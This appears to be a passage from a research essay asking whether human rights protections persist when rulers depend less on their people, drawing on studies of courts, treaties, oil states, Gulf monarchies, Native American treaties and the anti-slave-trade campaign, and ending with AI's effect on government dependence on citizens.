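| Law and order rating | 88%, 72% | 68%, 49% |

The differences were smaller on the other three measures, which came from US State Department reports, and some could have been due to chance. There was little evidence that strong courts discourage governments from ratifying.

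These results help to separate the effect of courts from that of elections, because the analysis also controlled for whether a country held contested elections. Among countries with the same kind of government, those with better courts tended to torture less. But even a country with the best courts still had roughly a three in four chance of both having ratified and having tortured somebody that year.

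The model also assumes that governments repress only people who threaten them, so it leaves out the farmer whose land the president's cousin wants.

Even honest judges need evidence to rule against a government, and some violations are easier to prove than others. A newspaper ban is usually a public document, but a prisoner who alleges torture may have only his word against that of several officers, in a criminal court that requires strong evidence. Lupu (2013), in *Best Evidence*, predicted that courts would enforce the treaty on civil and political rights unevenly for this reason. He found that joining the treaty significantly improved governments' respect for freedom of speech, association, assembly and religion, but did not improve their record on personal integrity rights such as freedom from torture.

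This seems to conflict with Powell and Staton's results, but they did not estimate what ratification itself added. Strong courts could deter torture through ordinary criminal law, in which case the treaty would contribute little. Lupu's findings are harder to reconcile with those of Chilton and Versteeg, who found that constitutional promises of free speech generally did not help. Perhaps a treaty brings in allies that a constitution does not, or perhaps one of the two results is wrong.

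Legislatures can also constrain a ruler. A veto player is a person or party who must agree before a policy can change. In *Legislative Veto Players and the Effects of International Human Rights Agreements* (2015), Lupu found that treaties did more good where the executive faced more veto players in the legislature. A president who wants a harsh new detention law has to get it past several parties. A party that expects the police to use the law against its own members can block it without any pressure from voters. But in most countries voters elect those parties, and a ruler who can rig elections can also choose the legislature.

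Judges have no police of their own, so the harder problem is explaining why governments obey them. Powell and Staton review several explanations and say scholars have not agreed on one. A party that expects to lose power may want fair courts when it is in opposition. A divided government may be unable to agree on how to punish its judges. Investors may refuse to invest where rulers can seize their money. Or the public may be ready to punish a government that defies a ruling.

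Only the last of these is popular leverage in the full sense, although the first usually depends on elections. The need for investors looks most likely to outlast the need for workers, but it mainly protects property. Powell and Staton mention Chile and Singapore as countries whose courts seem to have protected property rights better than human rights. The political scientist Lisa Hilbink found that judges in Chile under Pinochet granted only 10 of more than 5,400 habeas corpus petitions between 1973 and 1983. A ruler who depends on the owners of data centres might well maintain good commercial courts while ignoring other people's petitions.

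### Reports, complaints and trials

The UN's expert committees can make a government explain itself every few years, though they cannot force it to act. For each review, a ministry has to collect figures, a delegation has to answer questions in Geneva, and someone has to write down what the government will do before the next one. Hicks describes a study by Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons that compared how often 188 countries had reported under the women's rights treaty with later measures of women's political power and civil liberties. Each round of review was associated with a small improvement in these measures, and the improvements accumulated.

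In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), Creamer and Simmons set out four ways that treaty committee reviews might lead governments to honour their commitments. Officials who attend the reviews may absorb the committee's standards. Governments learn things they had never measured and get advice on what to do. Campaigners use the reviews to attract attention, and courts and committees develop the law. The first two could work without any public pressure. An autocrat may welcome evidence that girls in one province are leaving school early, since fixing the problem threatens nobody, but probably wouldn't welcome figures on deaths in custody.

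Governments that report diligently may be the ones that care about rights, so part of the improvement could be a selection effect. The diplomats whose interviews Hicks summarises also thought reviews worked better when campaign groups and individual governments took part.

Some committees also hear complaints from individuals, which allows a sharper test because researchers can see what a government does just after it loses a case. *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies* (Schoner 2023) examines this in 56 repressive countries that let people complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. Of 463 complaints about physical abuse, the committee rejected 47 without considering the merits, found no violation in 14, and found a violation in 398. Decisions took about four years on average, so governments could not easily predict their timing.

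Schoner found that a country's physical integrity scores improved slightly in years when the committee ruled against it, but not in years when victims merely filed complaints. This is some evidence that the rulings mattered, since the same activists were usually involved at both stages. The improvement came from cases in which a lawyer or organisation represented the victim, and rulings in other cases made no clear difference. Schoner argues that organisations publicise a ruling, which turns an obscure document in Geneva into an embarrassment for the government.

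The effect is small, and it lost statistical significance in some models that controlled for other kinds of public criticism, though those models covered fewer years. Hicks cites a study of 145 countries in which Emilie Hafner-Burton found that governments publicly shamed for abuses often reduced some while continuing or even increasing others.

Algeria shows how little a government may do in response to the committee. By 2021 the committee had issued 44 decisions on Algerian cases, many about people who disappeared in the 1990s, and the government had carried out none, according to an Al Jazeera article that Schoner quotes. Nassera Dutour, who speaks for a group of the families, told Schoner that the rulings still bother the government because it is "very aware of their image". But a government's image matters only if other people can act on what they think of it. In other work, Schoner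 found that trade with the European Union helps explain which repressive governments accept complaints in the first place, so some of the committee's influence probably comes from European customers.

Trials threaten the ruler personally. In *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (2010), Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink compared countries that had moved away from authoritarian rule, or had recently ended a civil war or become independent. Those that prosecuted officials for human rights crimes went on to have less repression than those that did not. Repression was also lower where neighbouring countries had held trials, which suggests that officials took note of trials abroad. But the trials may not have caused the difference, because governments that feel strong enough to put generals on trial may already be strong enough to control them.

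In 2016, more than 25 years after Hissène Habré lost power in Chad, a special tribunal in Senegal convicted him of crimes including torture and sentenced him to life in prison. Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, faced legal action sooner after leaving office. As president he had taken his country out of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for the gravest crimes, but the court kept its authority over killings committed before the exit. Philippine police arrested him in March 2025, after his family had fallen out with his successor, and sent him to The Hague.

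Both men were out of office. For a sitting ruler, the threat of a trial is worth roughly

chance of losing power × chance of a trial afterwards × cost of a trial

Suppose a trial would do a ruler 20 units of harm, and he has a one in four chance of being tried if he falls. If his chance of falling is 40 percent, the expected harm is 0.4 × 0.25 × 20 = 2 units. If better surveillance cuts his chance of falling to 4 percent, the expected harm drops to 0.2, even though the law and the court are unchanged. The threat of trial therefore depends heavily on whatever can remove a ruler. The public can remove him, but so can his colleagues, who sometimes benefit from having a rival imprisoned abroad. Lower officials may also fear a trial more than the ruler does, because a secure ruler can still hand them over.

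### When other governments attach a price

A trade agreement can give a government a new reason to respect rights. Suppose exporters in a poor country pay no tariffs in a rich one, on condition that their government does not torture. The government then has something to lose by torturing, and the exporters have a reason to complain if it does. Hicks summarises research by Hafner-Burton, who studied 177 countries and concluded that preferential trade agreements did more to change repressive behaviour than softer human rights agreements. These trade agreements had the most influence when the gains were large and the partner could take them away.

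Rights clauses in trade agreements are the clearest case of a promise that other governments can enforce. The selection problem remains, because a government that accepts a rights clause may already have been planning to reform. The rich partner also has to be willing to use the clause. Simmons found that governments tend to attach such conditions to agreements with small economies, so the evidence comes mostly from countries that needed the trade more than their partners did.

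In 2010 the European Union suspended special tariff cuts for Sri Lanka because the government was not properly carrying out three UN rights treaties, including the torture convention. Mahinda Rajapaksa's government accepted the loss and went on much as before. Voters removed Rajapaksa in 2015, the new government promised reforms, and the EU restored the tariff cuts in 2017. The tariff cuts may have encouraged the reforms, but Sri Lankans had to change the government first. In 2020 the EU withdrew tariff preferences on about a fifth of its imports from Cambodia, where the courts had dissolved the main opposition party, but the party did not come back.

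Foreign pressure may depend on the public in another country. The US Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1986, over President Reagan's veto, after years of campaigning by churches, students and black American organisations. Britain's campaign against the slave trade also drew on mass petitioning at home. People who have no leverage over their own rulers can therefore benefit from the leverage that citizens elsewhere have over theirs. This would help them much less if the governments of rich countries also came to need their own citizens less, and the same technology could cause that in many countries at about the same time.

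Governments may act against rights abuses abroad without a public campaign because they want to weaken a rival, keep refugees from leaving home or protect an industry from cheap prison labour. But these motives apply selectively, and a torturer who is a useful ally can expect an exemption.

### Who applies the pressure now

Outside pressure has weakened since most of this research appeared. In *Authoritarianism, Global Politics, and the Future of Human Rights*, Cordell and Dukalskis (2025) argue that authoritarian governments once mainly resisted pressure from the international rights system but now try to reshape it. These governments harass activists at home and abroad, discredit critics, form voting blocs in UN bodies and promote a version of human rights that puts sovereignty and economic development before civil liberties. For instance, when some states sought an investigation of China's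 treatment of the Uyghurs at the UN Human Rights Council in 2019, a coalition of mostly undemocratic states shielded China.

Cordell and Dukalskis think that American policy has made all this easier. The second Trump administration left the Human Rights Council, closed foreign aid programmes that had supported rights groups, and made the United States the first state to stop taking part in the reviews in which UN members assess each other's human rights records. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, including UN Women. Cordell and Dukalskis acknowledge that American support for human rights had always been selective, but they argue that the earlier hypocrisy came with money and diplomatic pressure.

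The State Department also cut sections from its yearly reports on other countries, including those on peaceful assembly and the harassment of rights groups. This affects the evidence as well as the victims, because researchers base scores on the reports, and an abuse that is no longer reported may look like an improvement.

Outside pressure continues: the EU still ties trade to rights, and its market is large. But this pressure varies with the foreign policy of a few governments, and an election in one of them can reduce it for people on another continent.

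Governments have hardly ever left the main UN human rights treaties, and some of those are difficult to leave. When North Korea tried to withdraw from the treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN Human Rights Committee replied that the treaty had no provision for withdrawal and did not allow it.

The departures have mostly been from courts, inspections and complaint procedures.

| Government | What it left |
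|---|---|
| Burundi, 2017, and the Philippines, 2019 | The International Criminal Court |
| Turkey, 2021 | The Council of Europe's convention on violence against women |
| Russia, 2022 | The European Convention on Human Rights, after the Council of Europe expelled it |
| Belarus, 2023 | The procedure for complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee |
| Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, announced in 2025 | The International Criminal Court |

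Belarus had lost 104 cases, more than any other country in Schoner's data, and had ignored many of the rulings. It still withdrew from the complaints procedure, which suggests that the rulings were a nuisance and that E was therefore a little above zero. The withdrawal also means that a government can lower E when the nuisance grows. Belarus is still a party to the treaty itself, but the treaty is much less of a burden now that Belarusian citizens cannot bring new complaints to the committee.

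Russia has done something similar with its commitments against torture. It remains in the UN convention, but in September 2025 Vladimir Putin signed a law to leave the separate European one, which lets foreign inspectors visit prisons and talk to inmates alone.

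## How rights fared where rulers had little need of the people

Many rulers have needed less from their people than usual, and their record partly tests the three views. Some governments have lived on oil revenue and hardly taxed anyone. The United States signed treaties with American Indian nations while those nations were losing the power to resist it. Modern democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again. If rights last only while people have leverage, they should have shrunk wherever leverage did. If commitments work by helping people organise, old promises should have kept working only where somebody could still use them to apply pressure. If commitments can bind without popular pressure, at least some powerless people should have kept their rights.

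### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. In the economist Hazem Beblawi's definition, only a few people produce this income and the majority only receive or spend it. Such a government can ignore a tax strike, but it still needs soldiers, clerks and engineers.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) scored 113 states from 0 to 10 for democracy between 1971 and 1997. After allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's previous score, a state's score was about a third of a point lower for every ten percentage points of its economy that fuel exports had made up five years earlier. For Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth 46 percent of the economy in 1995, this implies a loss of about 1.5 points. Metals and ores had a similar effect. Food and other crops did not, which fits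 the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them before the state gets any.

Ross also found that states that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and sales became more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the apparent effect of oil by 17 percent. Oil states also spent more on their armed forces but did not employ a larger share of their workers in them. Taxes and military budgets therefore seem to explain only a modest part of the effect. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross cites, doubted the link with taxes altogether. He thought heavy taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

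Comparing countries has the same weakness here as in the treaty studies, which is that the differences between them may predate the supposed cause. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with its own past.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported that data going back to 1800 showed no general tendency for resource wealth to make a country less democratic. They also plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in only eight of them and to increase in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

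In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year until Mexico did in 1918, so the first century of data was of little use for judging oil's effects. Foreign companies then kept much of the profit for decades, until governments nationalised their oil industries. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Dictatorships with and without oil became democracies about equally often between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without oil did so more than twice as often.

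They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had no control group. The oil states became a little more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries became much more democratic, so oil probably did not help.

If this is right, oil did little political harm until governments collected the revenue. The same might be true of income from AI, in which case it would matter a good deal whether states or companies received it. But Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that scholars have mistaken the results of particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide effect of oil. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil on any of them.

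A newer study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), followed 36 countries from ten years before their oil production peaked to twenty years after. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the average for the group. Fifteen years after it, their scores were about 9 percentage points higher than that trend would predict, and about 13 points higher in countries where production peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, and protests became more common.

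This is better evidence than a comparison between Kuwait and Denmark, because the year production peaks depends a lot on geology and is hard for rulers to predict. The evidence still covers only 36 countries, and they remained much less democratic than countries without oil. State killings and torture did not decline for about ten years after the peak, so a government that starts to need its people again may take a long time to treat prisoners better.

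Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, write that scholars still disagree on whether oil harms democracy in general, but that there is substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule. Guyana was already holding elections when it began pumping oil in 2019. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that oil has not transformed its politics as resource-curse theory predicts, though it may be too soon to judge.

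### Oil and physical abuse

A country can become less democratic without torturing more people, so a separate set of studies covers physical integrity rights. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argued that censorship costs a ruler less when revenue does not come from taxes. *A political economy of human rights* (DeMeritt and Young, 2013) extends this argument to killing, torture and imprisonment, because a ruler who relies on taxes loses revenue when people are killed or imprisoned.

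They tested this on 141 states between 1977 and 1999, using a nine-point scale on which 0 meant almost no killing, torture, disappearance or political imprisonment and 8 meant that all four were common. They counted a state as an oil exporter if fuel brought in more than a third of its export revenue. With everything else at typical values, an exporter was 5.8 percentage points less likely to score 2 and 6.2 points more likely to score 4. Its chance of the worst score rose by only 0.1 points. In *The Devil's Excrement as Social Cement*, de Soysa and Binningsbø (2009) also found more political terror in states rich in oil or minerals, using data from 1980 to 2002.

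Oil seems to produce moderately brutal governments more often than extremely brutal ones. DeMeritt and Young suggest that oil protects a ruler from losing tax revenue but not from a later uprising, so he still has a reason to hold back. If they are right, then in the inequality M + A + E + I ≥ G, oil removes the part of M that comes from lost revenue but leaves the part that comes from fear of revolt.

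Their result has the usual weaknesses. They controlled for each country's score in the previous year but not for all permanent differences between countries. When they controlled for whether a country was in the Middle East or North Africa, exporters still looked more abusive, but the link between abuse and oil and gas income per person was significant on only one of three measures.

They also controlled for ratification of rights treaties, and oil states remained more abusive by the same margin. This does not show whether a treaty does less good in an oil state than elsewhere. On the mobilization view it should, because there is less pressure for the treaty to strengthen. Comparing the effect of ratification in states with and without oil would be one of the most direct tests of that view.

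### Where institutions came before the wealth

Norway and Botswana are the usual examples of countries that found great natural wealth and did well. In *Natural Resources*, Ploeg (2011) asks why they succeeded when so many others failed. A popular answer is that they already had institutions that could control the money.

Norway adopted its constitution in 1814 and had given all adults the vote by 1913. Drillers found the first big oil field in its waters in 1969. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued that Norway's civil service and parliament already had routines for settling disputes, correcting mistakes and keeping private interests away from public money. Norway was also prosperous enough that it did not urgently need new revenue.

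Norwegians kept most of their leverage over their government when the oil money came in, so their experience doesn't show that good institutions can replace leverage. The government continued to tax them heavily, put much of the oil money into a savings fund and limited how much of it each budget could use. It also needed their votes and conscripted their sons. In 1995, fuel exports were worth about 13 percent of Norway's economy, compared with 46 percent of Kuwait's. Norway shows that a democracy can receive a windfall without losing its rights, but it is weak evidence about governments that can do without their people.

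Botswana depended far more on minerals, which made up 35 percent of its economy in 1995, and diamond mining employs few people. It held its first general election in 1965, a year before independence and two years before prospectors found the large diamond deposit at Orapa. Tswana chiefs had long discussed decisions in public assemblies, where men could criticise them. The first president, Seretse Khama, came from the ruling family of a district with diamonds, and his government transferred mineral rights from the tribes to the state. The country has held regular elections since 1965. The same party won them all until 2024, when it lost badly during a slump in the diamond market and handed over power peacefully.

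The San, some of whom lived by hunting and gathering in the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, had much less power than Botswana's other citizens because they were few and poor and the state did not need their work. The government moved most of the reserve's residents out in 1997 and 2002. They sued, and in 2006 the High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully. The government then let only the people named in the case return freely, and it stopped them from using a borehole until they won a second case in 2011. The courts restrained the government on behalf of people with almost no leverage, but slowly and only in part. They could do even that because most Batswana had their own reasons to want working courts.

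Two successful countries are too few to show whether institutions made the difference. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, provide a sharper test from Brazil. Since 1997, a fixed formula has divided offshore oil royalties among local governments according to their coastline, their population and the price of oil. Mayors cannot influence any of these, so the allocation is close to random. Among about 950 municipalities, royalties helped incumbents win re-election where local institutions were weak. These incumbents hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns.

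This supports the idea that institutions matter, and it avoids most of the problems of comparing Norway with Venezuela. However, it concerns local elections in a country with national courts and a national press. The mayors also spent the money on winning votes, so they still needed voters' support.

### The Gulf monarchies

Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had far weaker checks on their rulers when oil money arrived. None of the four taxes its citizens' personal income. Most working citizens of Kuwait and Qatar have government jobs, and the state provides education and health care. Political rights are much more limited. Saudi Arabia has no elected national legislature and bans political parties. Kuwait long had an outspoken parliament, but the emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years.

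These governments look after their citizens despite hardly needing their work, which counts against a simple version of the leverage view. Fear of unrest explains some of the generosity. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending, including housing and 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry. But the state's payments to citizens began before 2011 and continued after the uprisings failed. Family ties, religion and a belief that the oil belongs to the nation may all play a part. This record is mildly encouraging about whether powerful actors would let the rest of humanity starve, but less so about whether they would allow free speech.

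By contrast, the economies of Qatar and the Emirates would stop without migrant workers, as close to nine in ten residents are foreigners. Yet under the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, a worker's right to stay has depended on one employer, and many employers have confiscated passports or withheld wages. In August 2022, a few months before Qatar hosted the World Cup, migrants protested in Doha because a company had not paid them for months. The police detained some of the protesters, and Qatar deported a number of them.

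Employers need migrant workers but rarely need any particular one. An employer can send a builder home the day after a complaint and find a replacement through a recruiter in Nepal. Independent unions are illegal in most of these countries, so workers can seldom strike.

Workers' home governments can sometimes withhold labour on their behalf. In February 2018 the Philippines banned its citizens from taking new jobs in Kuwait, after police there found the body of a Filipina maid, Joanna Demafelis, in a freezer. By May, Kuwait had signed an agreement that forbade employers to keep domestic workers' passports. Qatar made larger changes after union representatives filed a complaint at the UN's labour agency in 2014 and the coming World Cup drew reporters to its building sites. By 2021 it had introduced a minimum wage and let workers change jobs without their employer's permission. Enforcement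 has been patchy, but the law improved for people who had no vote, no union and no right to remain. This suggests that outside pressure can help, at least where the government cares about its reputation.

Bahrain's monarchy comes closest to being able to rule by force without relying on the population. The monarchy is Sunni, while most citizens are Shia. It has long recruited police and soldiers from Sunni communities abroad, including in Pakistan and Jordan, who have no relatives among the protesters. When mass protests began in 2011, these forces stayed loyal, and troops from Saudi Arabia arrived to support the government. Although Bahrain had joined the UN Convention against Torture in 1998, an independent commission appointed by the king later found that the security services had tortured many detainees and that five people had died as a result.

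The commission's frank report suggests that Bahrain's rulers felt some need to answer criticism, probably more from Washington than from protesters at home. They carried out some of its recommendations, but a few years later they dissolved the main opposition party.

### Treaties with a weakening party

Rulers of oil states usually had little need of their people from the time the state took its modern form. Treaties between the United States and American Indian nations allow a comparison over time, because the United States kept making the same kind of promise while the balance of power changed. It never depended on these nations for taxes or votes, but it did need them to trade, to stay out of alliances with Britain and, above all, not to fight.

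In the 1780s, the United States still needed the tribes' cooperation. According to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, fear of war led the federal government to send General Josiah Harmar to evict Americans who had settled on land guaranteed to the tribes by treaty. He evicted them, but more settlers came. In 1791, an alliance of Indian nations destroyed an American army in what is now Ohio, killing more than 600 soldiers. The War of 1812 ended any serious prospect of British help for the tribes, while the settler population grew quickly.

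Spirling found in a 2012 study that US treaties with American Indians became markedly harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger. He used software to compare the wording of about 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911, then placed each on a scale of harshness, using well-known mild and severe examples as reference points. He summarises the study in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s* (2014).

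Spirling also tested whether institutions mattered. In 1871 Congress ended the president's power to make treaties with Native American tribes, which gave the House of Representatives a say in these agreements for the first time. The new negotiators had different voters to please, but there is little sign that the terms changed. Spirling concludes that particular institutions make little difference to the weaker side when the other has overwhelming power.

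This is some of the clearest evidence for the leverage view, though it has two limits. The United States may have demanded more partly because cotton made land in the South far more valuable in these decades. G was therefore rising while M fell, and the wording of the treaties doesn't show how much each contributed. Spirling also measured only the terms the tribes signed, and a harsh treaty may still have left a tribe better off than a generous one if the government was more likely to keep it.

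The United States had a poor record of keeping its treaties with Indian nations. When Congress stopped making such treaties in 1871, it agreed to honour the roughly 368 it had already ratified, according to American Indian's *1871*. One of these, from 1868, reserved the Black Hills of South Dakota for the Lakota and other Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. In 1903 the Supreme Court held that Congress could break a treaty with an Indian nation whenever it chose.

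Some of the promises nevertheless became useful again. In the 1850s, tribes in what is now Washington State gave up most of their land by treaty but kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" the settlers. For much of the next century, the state arrested tribal members for fishing. In the 1960s they began to fish in public and invite arrest, and in 1970 the federal government sued the state on the tribes' behalf. Judge George Boldt ruled in 1974 that the treaties entitled the tribes to up to half of the harvestable salmon. State officials and many fishermen resisted, but the Supreme Court largely upheld the ruling in 1979, and the tribes received their share.

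The tribes were still a tiny share of the state's population in 1974, and the economy did not need them. Without the treaties, they would have had no case to bring. This fits the mobilization view well, since the tribes had to campaign before the promise helped them. It also supports the claim that courts can make a government keep a promise to people it does not need. But it gives little reason for optimism, because by then the people who signed the treaties had been dead for decades.

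### People outside the workforce

Retired people bring the state little revenue and cost it a great deal. Rich democracies spend roughly 8 percent of national income on public pensions. If governments supported people only for the return they bring, pensioners would be among the first to lose support, along with people too severely disabled ever to work.

Pensioners' votes are much of the reason this has not happened. In July 2024 the British government withdrew a winter fuel payment from about ten million pensioners. It did badly in local elections the following May, and in June it restored the payment to most of them. Younger voters also have reason to support pensions, because they have parents and expect to grow old. In the inequality, pensioners no longer have the part of M that comes from work, but they still have the part that comes from votes.

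The rights of people who cannot vote are harder to explain. German law barred more than 80,000 people from federal elections until 2019, when the constitutional court ruled that they must be allowed to vote. They had been barred because a court had appointed someone to manage all their affairs, in most cases because of a disability or mental illness. Even without the vote, they had a legal right to care, and killing or beating them was a crime. Their families could vote, so popular pressure remained possible, but the families were too few to swing many elections. Most Germans seem simply to have thought it wrong to neglect such people.

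The Nazi government, which had abolished free elections, murdered about 70,000 patients in gas chambers in 1940 and 1941, most of them disabled or mentally ill. A surviving document records how much the state calculated it had saved on their food. The regime stopped the gassings in August 1941, after relatives had grown suspicious and Bishop Clemens von Galen had denounced the killings from the pulpit. It was fighting a war and wanted to keep up morale among people like those relatives. The little protection the victims had seems to have come from the regime's need for other people's support. After the gassings stopped, doctors and nurses went on killing patients less visibly, with drugs and starvation.

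Elections did not guarantee decent treatment either. American states sterilised about 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of them because officials considered them mentally unfit to have children, and the Supreme Court approved the practice in 1927. Disabled people had much the same economic importance then as now, and their rights improved mainly because attitudes changed and they organised. Congress banned discrimination against them in federally funded programmes in 1973, but the government delayed the rules needed to enforce the ban. In April 1977, more than a hundred disabled people occupied a federal building in San Francisco for over three weeks, until the responsible minister signed the rules. The protesters could not have hurt the economy by going on strike, but officials found it embarrassing to break a written promise, and the public could see the protest on television.

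These examples show that people can keep valuable rights without being needed as workers. They are much weaker evidence that people can keep those rights when nobody else is needed either. Governments depend on the taxpayers who fund disability benefits and the nurses who provide care, and many of these taxpayers and nurses love someone who receives that care.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

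Africans on slave ships had no leverage over the British Parliament. Britain dominated the Atlantic slave trade at the start of the nineteenth century, and sugar from its West Indian colonies was worth about 4 percent of its national income in 1805–06. Britain banned its subjects from the trade in 1807 and then spent decades trying to stop everyone else from taking part.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that more than 5,000 Britons died in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, most of them sailors who caught diseases off West Africa. They also estimate that the campaign cost Britain an average of nearly 2 percent of its national income a year between 1807 and 1867, or roughly one full year's income in total. Most of this was trade and sugar production that Britain gave up, so the figure depends on how much richer slavery would have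 made it.

Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan on how members of Parliament voted on the navy's patrols against the slave trade. They found that members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the trade on principle. British planters also had a selfish reason to want the patrols, since they could no longer import slaves themselves and their rivals in Cuba and Brazil still could. But many people objected to the cost, and some members tried to end the patrols. In the most famous vote on ending them, in 1850, the patrols survived by 232 to 154. The prime minister, Lord John Russell, had threatened to resign if he lost, so some members may have voted for the patrols only to save the government.

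This is the best evidence that the term I in the inequality can be large. A powerful state made heavy sacrifices, out of scruple, for foreigners who could neither reward nor punish it. But those scruples were partly the public's. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, and Kaufmann and Pape attribute much of the campaign's persistence to Protestant reformers whose support governments needed in Parliament.

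Rights commitments played a part in the campaign against the slave trade. Martinez argues in *Slave Trade on Trial* that treaties, enforced by international and national courts, were essential to ending the trade. Under treaties with Britain, countries such as Spain and Portugal let the Royal Navy search their ships, and courts with judges from Britain and the other treaty country decided whether to free the people on board.

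Brazil's treaty promise to end the slave trade had little effect until Britain used force. Brazil agreed with Britain in 1826 to end the trade within a few years, and in 1831 it passed a law against it. Brazilians are said to have called this a law "for the English to see", and traders went on to land several hundred thousand more Africans. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized or burned slave ships. Brazil passed a stricter law within months and enforced it, and the trade soon collapsed.

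Scruples also had limits when influential people at home stood to lose money. Britain kept slavery itself in its Caribbean colonies until the 1830s. When Parliament abolished slavery there, it paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

### How closely these cases resemble a state run by AI

Every past ruler relied on at least some human soldiers and officials, so each of these cases resembles a state run largely by AI but differs from it in important ways.

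| Case | What resembles a state run largely by AI | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Oil states | Revenue depends little on the population's work | Soldiers, police and clerks are still people, and rulers still fear revolt |
| Norway and Botswana | A democracy receives wealth that few people produce | Voters keep control, and Norway also keeps taxing them |
| Gulf citizens | The state supports people whose work it hardly needs | Citizens are few, and many belong to families and tribes that rulers want on their side |
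| Gulf migrants | Employers can replace any worker who complains | Their work is still essential, and their home countries can withhold it |
| Bahrain's foreign police | The people using force have few ties to the crowd | They can still quit, disobey or demand more pay |
| American Indian nations | One side grows stronger while its promises stay the same | The stronger side wanted their land more than it wanted their obedience |
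| Pensioners and disabled people | They keep rights without working | Other people work, vote and care about them |
| Victims of the slave trade | They could not put any pressure on Britain | British voters and petitioners could |

Bahrain, with its foreign police, is probably the most useful comparison for a ruler who does not need the people for force, and the oil states for one who does not need them for revenue, though neither comparison is close. Foreign police officers have to eat and sleep, and they may leave if the ruler treats them badly. If a government had both oil-like income and machines that followed orders, researchers could not predict the result from the statistical studies of oil by simply adding the effects of the two conditions. Such a government might also lack the fear of revolt that seems to have restrained the oil states DeMeritt and Young studied.

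In the encouraging cases, pensioners, disabled people and Africans on slave ships benefited from the concern of others who still had votes, money or the ability to make trouble. In this important respect, these cases are the furthest from an AI-run state. Nobody in these examples depended on the kindness of rulers alone, except perhaps the citizens of the Gulf monarchies, who have received a comfortable income but very little freedom to complain.

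## How far AI reduces a government's need for its people

Oil can free a ruler from needing people's work, but not from fearing their revolt. AI has so far come closer to removing the fear of revolt than the need for work. Governments still get most of their money from people who work, while software already does much of the surveillance that once took hundreds of thousands of informers. Software also handles some office work, and drones do a growing share of the killing in wars. Such a government has about as much reason as before to keep its people healthy and educated, but it can spend less on stopping them from organising.

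### Revenue and work

In 2024 individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of the US government's revenue, and corporate income tax about 11 percent, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Some individual income comes from investments, but most of it is wages. In the average OECD country, personal income taxes and social security contributions make up about half of tax revenue, and people also pay much of their sales tax out of wages. China's government gets only about 8 percent of its tax revenue from personal income tax. It relies more on taxes collected from companies, so it might more easily fund itself with income from AI, but for now those companies still need workers.

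AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can do some of this work. The research group METR measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

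Most of those tasks involve software, and ordinary jobs are messier. Epoch AI, another research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

The effect on employment appears smaller still. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and AI is only one possible cause. Even if AI caused all of it, the gap would be less than 1 percent of American employment. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

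So the part of M that comes from work and taxes has hardly shrunk yet. If it does shrink, unrest may grow at first. Graduates whom no firm has hired can't strike, but a large number of them would have the time and a motive to protest.

### Running offices

Computers were replacing officials' judgement long before modern AI. In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines had handed nearly every decision to software. A camera photographs a number plate and a computer issues the fine. People still write the rules and answer complaints, but no clerk handles the ordinary case, so no clerk can quietly obstruct it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect more capable AI to automate decisions that have so far needed human discretion.

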